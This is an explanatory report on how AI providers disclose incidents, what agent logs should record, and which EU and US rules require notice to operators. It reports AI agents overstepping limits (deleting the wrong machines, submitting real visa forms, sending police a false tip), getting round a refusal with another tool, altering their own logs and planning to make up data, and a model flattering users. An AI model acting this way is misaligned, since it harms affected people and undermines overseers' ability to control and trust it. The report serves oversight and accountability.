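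The new deadlines would have made a large difference in some of these cases. OpenAI discovered the misuse of the access key ten days after it happened, but took another 114 days to publish it. It discovered Sol's instructions to itself on 9 July, the day of Sol's general release, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Customers then used the model for almost ten weeks before the report appeared. But the deadlines start at discovery, so they would not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. The lake incident seems to date from October 2025, and OpenAI discovered it only the following May.

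Other developers have disclosed incidents, often months after they happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which appeared two weeks before OpenAI's procedure, describes changes that followed break-ins by the company's models and plans for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In October Anthropic disclosed more cases. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form. When it failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, as The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports.

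*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the dates for the false tip. The model sent it in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. That was fairly soon after detection, but the police had already had the tip for about two months. These disclosures came out of particular investigations, whereas OpenAI has set itself deadlines for future cases. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no common standard.

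### Choosing a form

A public report helps researchers and other developers, but a nurse is unlikely to read it. Other forms reach people closer to the decision.

A changelog can include minor changes, because people consult it only when they suspect a problem. A hospital's software could pick out the relevant entries if the provider published them in a machine-readable format, but Abraham and Bucknall found only two of nine providers that did.

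A one-page label would be more useful to someone choosing a product or deciding what permissions to give it. It could list the version, the uses the provider tested it for, error rates for important groups, and the most serious known misbehaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, deleting data without permission would have belonged near the top. The provider would have to reissue the label with every version. Otherwise the label could misdescribe the product, as the 737 MAX manual did when it described a broken alert as working.

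Some warnings have to appear while the operator is working. OpenAI now monitors certain models' reasoning and actions when customers use them through its API, and can stop a conversation that looks risky. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag is a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the agent disobeyed instructions, and the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. Developers could more easily decide how to respond if they also knew what share of these flags identified real problems. Like OpenAI's internal monitor, the API monitor may raise a flag only after the damage is done.

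Direct notice is best when the provider knows which deployers a fault has affected. In the earlier example of a rare fault spread across many sites, a short message could tell each affected crew that other sites had the same fault. The message has to include the important facts, unlike AECL's letter about the Therac-25, which didn't mention an injured patient. It also has to reach the right person, which OpenAI's email about Medicare at first did not. Providers and deployers should therefore agree on a contact in advance.

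Any of these forms can include a base rate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes a web page where OpenAI publishes test results, such as how often its models make things up, and updates them after release. A useful statement about a particular fault would be more specific, for example that version 4.2 showed the fault in about 10 of every 100,000 tasks between January and June, counting only cases that the provider's monitor could recognise. If the provider found no cases, it should still give the number of tasks it checked, because by the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 is compatible with a rate of one in 1,000.

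### Objections to disclosure

Publishing a fault before it is fixed can help attackers. Software companies have long dealt with this by telling the affected organisation first. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers security flaws that its staff find in other people's software, favours private contact with the maker and avoids public trackers by default. A provider could similarly warn the deployers at risk, fix the fault and then publish. With thousands of deployers, somebody would probably leak the warning, so the provider could say which feature to switch off without explaining how to exploit the fault.

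A hospital's security staff could closely follow CVE, the usual public list of software vulnerabilities, and still not learn from it that a model had started to behave differently. OpenAI publishes security flaws in its own products there, but excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as made-up answers.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence. The sepsis notice reveals nothing about the model's weights, training data or design, and a hospital with enough patients and time could work out most of the figures itself. A provider that doesn't want competitors to know how many customers it has can publish rates without totals, though readers would then be less able to judge how certain the rates are. A component log needs only the date and kind of each change, not the text of a new prompt. Published rates make it easier for buyers to compare products, which some providers may dislike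 for commercial reasons, but they don't reveal trade secrets.

*Alarm fatigue*, the tendency to stop responding to warnings that come too often, is a serious problem for notices on a ward. Suppose a hospital uses 20 AI products and each changes six times a year, about as often as the model behind the name deepseek-chat. If everyone received every notice, each person would get 120 a year, more than two a week. If only one change in ten crosses the threshold for a notice, a nurse who uses three of the products would get about two a year. This seems manageable, but Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested their banner on clinicians and call for research on how different designs affect people's reliance.

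The most difficult objection is that providers decide what to report about themselves. OpenAI said its first six reports did not cover every case it knew about, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders revealed them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service for sharing software. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them can also appear less safe, so the number of reports is a poor way to compare companies.

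Honest reporting also carries legal risks because, as Hoefer points out, a frank account of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. A short warning to deployers could leave out most of that. Services Australia needed to know that its portal had a weakness, but it could have fixed the weakness without knowing who at OpenAI had read which log. The warning would still show when the company knew about the problem, so a cautious lawyer might advise waiting.

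David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October. In the essay that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that the problem lies in the companies' culture and goes deeper than specific rules or new laws. In the newsletter, thezvi adds that people determined to game a set of rules will always find a way. That is a good reason not to rely on a company's promise alone, but a weaker argument against fixed triggers, because an outside auditor could compare a provider's published notices with its internal records and ask about any change or incident missing from the notices.

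## What should logs record so that unusual behaviour can be recognised?

An auditor can find an incident that a provider left out of its notices only if someone recorded the run in which it happened. To judge whether the behaviour was unusual, the auditor also needs records of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### What to record about each run

A log has to include the task, preferably in the user's own words, and the agent's authority, meaning what it may read, change or delete and who allowed it. When GPT-5.6 Sol cleared the wrong three virtual machines, a list of its commands would have shown only that an agent with permission to delete three machines had cleared three. A reader could spot the mistake only by comparing the commands with the request.

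*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep an agent's inputs, outputs and timing, but record permissions and written reasoning less consistently. Software can copy inputs and outputs automatically, but someone has to link each permission to the action it covers.

The table shows an invented record of one run, by an agent that edits files for a hospital's office.

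| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time, version and configuration | 14 May, 10:32; dated snapshot; system prompt 12; temperature 0 |
| Task | "Correct the dates in the June rota" |
| Authority | May read the whole folder; may change only the rota |
| Inputs and actions | Read three files; changed the rota; changed the staff list |
| Refusals and retries | System refused the change to the staff list; agent made it with another tool |
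| Human intervention | Clerk restored the staff list at 11:05 |
| Outcome | Rota correct; staff list wrong for 33 minutes |

The first row has to contain the model's snapshot name, not an alias, because an alias may point to a different model by the time anyone reads the log. The hospital can't see changes on the provider's servers, but if it logs exact times, it can later match its own problems to the provider's list of updates.

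The row on actions will usually be the longest. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists events worth recording, including permission checks, network requests, uses of login credentials and changes to the agent's memory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds each tool's output to these, since a misleading document or search result may explain what the agent did next.

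Logs should record refusals, even though a refused action changes nothing. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal had just failed to get data elsewhere, and a log of only successful actions would have left out that failure. Logs should also record interventions, which are easy to omit. The Lion Air captain didn't record that his crew had used the cutout switches. If the clerk restores the staff list every week without recording it, the agent will appear to be working well.

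### Why a detailed log is not enough

An investigator could reconstruct the run almost completely from these seven entries, but couldn't tell whether the agent changes the wrong file every week or has done it once in 10,000 runs. That requires a count of similar cases and a count of all runs, preferably broken down by version and type of task.

Repeating the run may not show whether the behaviour was unusual. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that AI incidents can be hard to reproduce because a system may give different outputs under similar conditions. If the agent leaves the staff list alone on the second attempt, what it did on the first may be rare or may happen in about half of all runs.

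*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how monitoring software can learn a baseline from past runs and flag unfamiliar sequences of tool calls or unusual access to files. But if the agent has been changing the wrong files since its first day at the hospital, software trained on those runs will treat this as normal, so the hospital also needs to know what happens elsewhere.

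### Comparing a site with the fleet

Suppose the provider reports that its agent makes an unrequested file change in 1 of every 1,000 runs across the fleet. The hospital finds 4 in its own 1,000 runs, where it would expect 1. The *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of seeing k rare, independent events when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 1, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three cases are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%. They add up to about 98.1%, and the rest is the probability of four or more:

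P(4 or more) = 1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

A site with the fleet's rate would therefore record at least four cases about 2% of the time, which is different from the hospital having a 2% chance of being typical. If the provider serves 1,000 typical sites with as many runs each, about 19 of them will reach four by chance, so one such report would give the provider little reason for alarm.

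The hospital can reasonably suspect that its rate is above the fleet's, but it can't conclude that it is four times as high. At the 95% level, four cases in 1,000 runs are compatible with any rate from about 1.1 to 10.2 per 1,000.

Before blaming the model, the staff should check that they count the same thing as the provider. Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. For example, the hospital might count temporary files that the provider ignores. The staff should also check whether the four cases are independent, because four runs of one badly written task are closer to one event than to four. The hospital's runs may also be longer than most, or give the agent wider permissions, which would make the fleet average the wrong comparison.

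If the difference remains after these checks, the hospital can count again over the next 1,000 runs. A typical site would again have a 2% chance of four or more cases, while a site with a true rate of 4 per 1,000 would have a 57% chance. Four or more cases in the second count would therefore be strong evidence of a real difference. Fewer than four would be only weak evidence against one, because a site with the higher rate would still have a 43% chance of that result.

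The 2% figure also assumes that the hospital decided to count this behaviour before it saw the results. Suppose it tracks 50 independent behaviours, each with one expected case in a month's 1,000 runs, and investigates whenever any of them reaches four cases. Even if nothing is wrong, it will average about one false alarm a month (50 × 0.019), with a 62% chance of at least one in any month (1 − 0.981⁵⁰).

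Raising the threshold to six cases would reduce false alarms to about one every three years. But if a behaviour's true rate rose to 4 per 1,000, it would then trigger an alarm in only about one month in five. A sensible compromise is to use the lower threshold for a few harmful behaviours chosen in advance and the higher one for everything else. A deleted patient database deserves an investigation the first time it happens, whatever the threshold.

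### Recorders in aircraft, robots and cars

Engineers have designed recorders for other machines, mostly to explain accidents. Large aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems. They argued that investigators would need one to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one.

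| Recorder | What it keeps | Who holds the data | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Controls, sensors and autopilot settings, typically for the last 17 to 25 hours | The airline, until investigators take the recorder after an accident | Accident investigators; airlines for their own safety monitoring |
| Ethical black box | A robot's sensor data, movements and decisions, ideally with reasons | Normally the robot's operator | Meant mainly for accident investigators and safety certifiers |
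| Recorder for automated driving | Actions of the driving system and the driver, and their effects | The car's owner; the manufacturer may hold data the car transmits | Depends on national law; often the owner, and investigators after a crash |
| Current AI agent logs | Usually prompts, replies, tool calls and timing | Split between provider and deployer | Whoever the provider or deployer allows |

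Most of these recorders overwrite old data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. That can be enough to explain a crash, but not to show whether the car often brakes late. Many airlines also copy data from ordinary flights and look for trends, so they can check whether something that happened on one flight happens often.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. Each record carries a date and time, and the recorder can store the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?"

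The draft has a significant weakness for recognising unusual behaviour. It requires the robot's name and manufacturer but makes the version number optional. The recorder also holds only one record describing the robot, so after an update it might show the new version next to actions by the old one. An investigator who had only the recorder could then overlook the update as a possible cause of an accident.

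The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) suggests building an ethical black box into an automated driving system to record what both the system and the driver do. If the log left out the driver's actions, a car that stopped safely because the driver braked would look like one that stopped by itself. The hospital's log records the clerk's intervention for the same reason.

AI agents are also difficult to log because no single recorder captures everything. Software inside the agent's program can record the agent's plan and which tool it chose. Software at the boundary, such as a gateway that all network traffic passes through, can record what actually left the system, but its records may not show which task or agent was responsible. Wang and colleagues found that few logging methods combine the two.

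*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers build the logging and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them, while deployers protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them would keep their records consistent. The logs would still have gaps where agents from different companies interact. The software researcher Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that no single company can see everything in these interactions, because half of what happens is on someone else's system.

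### What OpenAI tells customers about a flag

Through misalignment monitoring for its Astra models, OpenAI gives customers some of its own observations. The monitor flags cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions while accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. In the invented example, it might flag the change to the staff list, but probably not a wrong date in the rota.

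When OpenAI pauses a ChatGPT or Codex conversation as a precaution, the user can usually open an explanation and sometimes let the conversation continue. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a detailed explanation may not be available on a mobile phone or to customers with *zero data retention*, whose request content OpenAI does not keep, and those conversations cannot resume.

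A company that uses the API learns less. If the monitor blocks a request, the company's software receives an error code. The company can also sign up for alerts, which at first contain only an identification number that its software can use to retrieve the type of concern, the identifiers of the request and reply, and whether OpenAI registered a block. The alert may also give a reason, but OpenAI describes this as a category, not a transcript. A company that has kept no records of its own may therefore know when an agent did something worrying but be unable to find out what it did.

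Whether the monitor covers an agent's requests depends on a technical choice that the people supervising the agent may not know about. The monitor does not cover requests sent through OpenAI's older Chat Completions API. For requests sent through the newer Responses API, OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation only if the customer uses certain features that preserve its context. According to the developer documentation, OpenAI still monitors other Responses requests and can send alerts about them, but the help page mentions monitoring only for requests that use those features. A customer who relies on the alerts should ask which description is correct.

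OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history, and the details it documents don't include how often other customers receive the same alert. A company can count its own alerts per 1,000 covered runs and look for a jump after an update. A jump could come from a change in the monitor rather than the agent, so the company should check some of the flagged runs against its own log.

### Sharing near misses

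In the invented run, the agent got around a refusal and changed the staff list. If its second attempt had also failed, the clerk would have had nothing to repair, but the hospital could have learned just as much about the agent. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA call such an event a "control near-miss", meaning one that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

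Established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Two public databases of AI incidents had 905 and 657 entries in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone could submit a case to either, and one accepted near harms, but neither offered an incentive to report. An operator whose agent tried and failed to open a forbidden file has little reason to report the attempt to a public database, especially if the report might embarrass the hospital.

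Aviation deals with this reluctance by letting pilots and others report problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA runs this system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot penalise pilots, so a pilot can describe a mistake without sending it straight to the regulator. For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly recommends keeping reporting separate from liability and making investigators independent of both the companies and their regulators.

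Fear of liability is an obstacle to AI companies sharing near misses. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' document encourages companies to share them voluntarily but does not address legal privilege, the protection that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The article advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, which could slow sharing.

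A useful shared report would be short. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes that it include the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond them, the evidence, how people detected and contained it, and any effect on others. It should also give the model's version and the number of comparable runs. The UK's AI Security Institute gave such a number when it reported unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate of about 8% is a poor guide to ordinary use. Another laboratory running similar tests could still compare its results with the institute's.

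Most confidential reports would not come with a total number of runs. If reports of a behaviour double, the behaviour may have become more common or people may have become more willing to report it. The reports are still useful, because other sites and the provider can learn from them what to count. An operator can also learn that somebody else has had the same problem, which Britain's sub-postmasters badly needed to know.

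### Review, privacy and retention

Reading 1,000 runs at five minutes each would take a person 83 hours, and OpenAI's search through its old records shows how much work a later review can take. The hospital can avoid most of that reading by having software compare the files an agent changed with the files it was allowed to change, and asking a person to read only the runs with mismatches. Someone should also read a random sample of the other runs to find problems the software doesn't check for.

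People notice some failures that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. An operator should therefore be able to report something odd with one click, and the software should attach the report to the record of the run in question.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk, particularly in a hospital, where prompts may contain patients' names and diagnoses. Removing the names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from disguised or aggregated data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests redacting sensitive fields and allowing access only for particular purposes.

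Deleting logs quickly also protects patients, but it can destroy the evidence. OpenAI sometimes discovered what its agents had done only months later, and a deployer that erased everything after 30 days could not check what had happened on its own systems. The deployer could delete the text early and keep monthly totals for much longer, such as "snapshot A, May, 1,000 runs, 4 unrequested changes". Those totals would preserve the baseline with far less risk to patients, though they would not be enough to explain an old case. For serious or unexplained events, the deployer would need to keep the full record until an investigation had finished.

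### How far to trust the record

A log can also mislead if its readers treat an agent's written reasoning as a reliable account of what it did. An agent may write that it is changing only the rota and then change the staff list. Eurasia Review argues that an agent's fluent explanation cannot replace tool logs, network records and accounts from the people affected. Some analysis tools also infer reasoning that the agent never wrote. Wang and colleagues point out that this moves the record further from what anyone observed.

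Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In its notes to itself, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to make up missing data, which its final answer might have hidden. An investigator can use such notes as leads, but the hospital should use the file system's records to count unrequested changes, rather than the agent's description of its work.

Logs have to be stored where the agent cannot alter them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents write to a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter their logs. If an agent can edit its log, a month with no unrequested changes recorded may mean only that the agent deleted the entries.

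## What do laws and official guidance require providers to tell operators?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will soon require providers to build logging into AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or sorts emergency patients, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Coding agents such as Codex normally fall outside this class, so these rules would not have helped the developers who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol.

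The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their providers significantly change the design, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Some hospitals could therefore use today's stroke software well beyond 2028 without benefiting from the new rules.

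### What the AI Act gives operators

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These state the system's purpose, how accurate it is, how the provider measured its accuracy, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. That would be an improvement on the public summaries of American medical devices, which rarely describe the patients.

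Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This seems to imply that they need to know what behaviour is normal. But the Act doesn't list base rates of odd behaviour among what the instructions must contain. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether accuracy figures are enough.

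Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but mostly doesn't specify what the records must contain. The Act sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. At the invented site with 300 tasks a month, that covers 1,800 tasks. If none of them showed a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1 in 600, by the rule of three. OpenAI took longer than six months to discover at least one of its incidents.

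Deployers must also give information to providers. A hospital must monitor the system and, if it may be dangerous, stop using it and warn the provider and the authorities (Article 26). The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers (Article 72). This should give providers better data on how the system behaves across sites, but the Act does not generally require them to send the pooled results back. If hundreds of sites had each seen the same fault once, the provider would have a clear duty to tell them only if the fault meant that the system no longer complied with the Act. Article 20 would then require it to correct the system and, where applicable, inform deployers.

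Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents* to the national authority. These are incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. Near misses do not count. The provider has two days to report a serious infrastructure disruption after becoming aware of it, ten days for a death and 15 for most other cases. For AI in medical devices, existing device rules govern most of these reports instead. Other hospitals have no right to a copy of the report.

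### Updates that trigger no new duty

A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after an update only if the update is a *substantial modification*. An update qualifies if it changes the system's intended purpose, for example by extending stroke software to children. It also qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count.

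Ferrario and Hatherley argue that this test is too coarse to protect operators. Retraining, a new threshold or a different interface can be permissible and still change how people ought to rely on the system. The update in their stroke example is one such change, so it triggers no new assessment. The provider's monitoring doesn't solve this problem either, because engineers write its records for other engineers.

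Article 13 narrows the gap somewhat, because the instructions must describe the changes that the provider planned in advance. A hospital buying the software could learn that the company would retrain it after a scanner upgrade, but it would not be told when the retraining had happened. The instructions must also be correct, so a provider that had published a figure for elderly patients would arguably have to revise it if the retraining changed it. But the provider could do so by replacing the instructions, which registrars do not read during a shift.

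Providers that plan their updates carefully have fewer new duties, which makes sense if the aim is to keep unsafe systems off the market. An assessor can check beforehand that the retrained software will remain accurate enough, but not whether the staff of a particular hospital will know that the software's advice has changed.

### Deadlines for general-purpose models

Different rules apply to providers of *general-purpose* models, such as the GPT and Claude models, which people can use for many tasks. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which providers can choose to sign, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

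- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

The time starts when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to operators or the public.

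The Medicare case shows why it matters who receives a report. OpenAI's security staff had documented the access by 12 August. If it had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, the first report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, and Services Australia would have learned of the weakness only if somebody passed the report on. The access might not have qualified as a serious breach, since Services Australia rated the impact as low.

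The AI Act also requires providers to document their models for companies that build products on them. The documentation includes a model's release date, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and providers have to update it for new versions. It doesn't have to cover how often the model invents facts or oversteps instructions. The code commits signatories to answer these companies' requests for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. A hospital that buys a finished product has to rely on the product's maker to pass on any important information.

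### The American definition of a control incident

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but on 16 October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents go beyond their instructions. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies note that they may also apply to deployers.

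NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise a policy, control or security measure. Whoever runs the agent must have imposed that policy, control or measure, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. The action need not affect anyone outside. If an attacker tricked the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed and so do not treat it as the main cause of a control incident. They distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target.

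Sol probably met this definition when it cleared the wrong three virtual machines, if the loss was significant, because the user had implicitly limited the job to the machines they named. The flattering version of GPT-4o and the retrained stroke software would not meet it, because neither crossed a boundary that someone had set for a task. The definition is useful for agents that overstep, but it leaves out most silent updates.

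The agencies' advice on whom to tell is in some ways better for outsiders than the European code. According to The National Law Review, the advice asks developers to notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' technical staff. It then asks developers to meet any legal reporting duties and voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA what the agent did and why. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Under this advice, OpenAI would have contacted Services Australia directly, though no law would have penalised it for waiting.

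In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company complains that the NIST document neglects the organisations that agents break into. None of the known victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main intended audience. The criticism is fair for the technical advice, which won't help a government department detect somebody else's agent. It applies less to the advice on notification, which is largely meant to help victims.

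Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. The National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and its definitions to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits.

Firmer federal rules may follow. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to flag them to the government. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. At state level, California has since January 2026 required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell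 an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reports to the state.

Most of these rules treat reporting as something companies do for governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body or authority. The slides define information sharing more broadly, as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A nurse or programmer who uses the system does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

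Future guidance may come closer to operators' needs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate part of its main incident guide for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That part could cover bad advice from software that nobody has hacked. In a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) noted repeated calls for further guidance.

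### Medical devices and aircraft

As with AI systems under the AI Act, updates may improve a medical device, but a full review of each one would be slow. Since 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA with the device. According to FDA guidance, the plan states which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

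These plans can give users more information than the AI Act's rules on planned changes do. The law allows the FDA to require labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and notifications if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. FDA guidance recommends using the label to tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the label to describe the change and the device's current performance. The plan should also explain how users will learn of updates.

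If the stroke software's maker followed this advice, the hospital would receive a description of the new version. The registrar might still not see it, because the guidance doesn't require a message on the triage screen. The guidance is only a recommendation, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to satisfy the FDA in some other way.

In the United States, the FDA also publishes many of the incident reports it receives about medical devices in a searchable database. Manufacturers must generally tell the FDA within 30 days about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. In 1986 the physicist Fritz Hager had to ask AECL whether other Therac-25 machines had overdosed patients. A physicist in his position today could search the database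 for similar reports, though it doesn't show how many treatments went well.

Congress responded to the two 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A manufacturer of large passenger aircraft must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls, or change the aircraft's path or speed, without a command from the crew. It must describe what the system does and how it can fail. It must also disclose any failure or operating condition that it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and report new information that would materially change its earlier account. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

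The law also requires the FAA to ensure that flight manuals describe such systems and explain what crews should do when one fails or behaves abnormally. MCAS moved the stabiliser without a command, so Boeing could no longer leave it out of the manual on the grounds that pilots would rarely encounter it. Boeing would also have had to disclose what its simulator test showed about slow responses to MCAS. It is less clear whether these provisions would have covered the broken *AOA Disagree* alert, which only displays information.

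When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which binds everyone who operates that design. If one airline discovers a fault, the others can therefore be required to act on it. General AI rules have no comparable way for authorities to pass on what they learn to the people who use the systems.

### The rules compared

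| Rule | Who tells whom | What | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, instructions for high-risk systems | Provider tells deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, planned changes | With the system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, serious incidents with high-risk systems | Provider tells national authority | Serious harm or disruption | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware | Binding from the same dates |
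| EU code for general-purpose models | Provider tells AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware | Voluntary to sign, though the AI Act itself requires reporting |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developer tells affected organisations, government and sometimes the public | Control incidents and near misses | As early as feasible for the public | Voluntary |
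| California's law on frontier AI | Developer tells the state | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Binding |
| FDA change control plans | Manufacturer tells FDA, and users through labelling | Planned changes and current performance | Before authorisation, then as changes are made | Manufacturers choose whether to submit a plan; much of the labelling advice is non-binding |
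| US aircraft law of 2020 | Manufacturer tells FAA; pilots learn through manuals | Systems that act without command, and dangerous failures | Before certification, then when new facts emerge | Binding |

Only the provisions in the first row and the last two are designed to inform the people who use the system. The incident deadlines are mostly for reports to authorities, and the European ones start when somebody becomes aware of the problem. According to TechRadar, 72 days passed before anyone detected the false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to Philadelphia's police. A 15-day deadline starting at detection would have allowed a report as late as 87 days after the tip.

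### The case against stricter duties

Applying aviation's rules to AI models could make some failures last longer. An aircraft's design changes slowly, while a provider may change a model's system prompt several times a month. When OpenAI realised that GPT-4o was flattering users, it changed the prompt the same night. If it had needed a regulator's approval, the old behaviour would probably have continued for days. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every change, but requiring providers to publish afterwards what they changed and when would not have delayed the fix.

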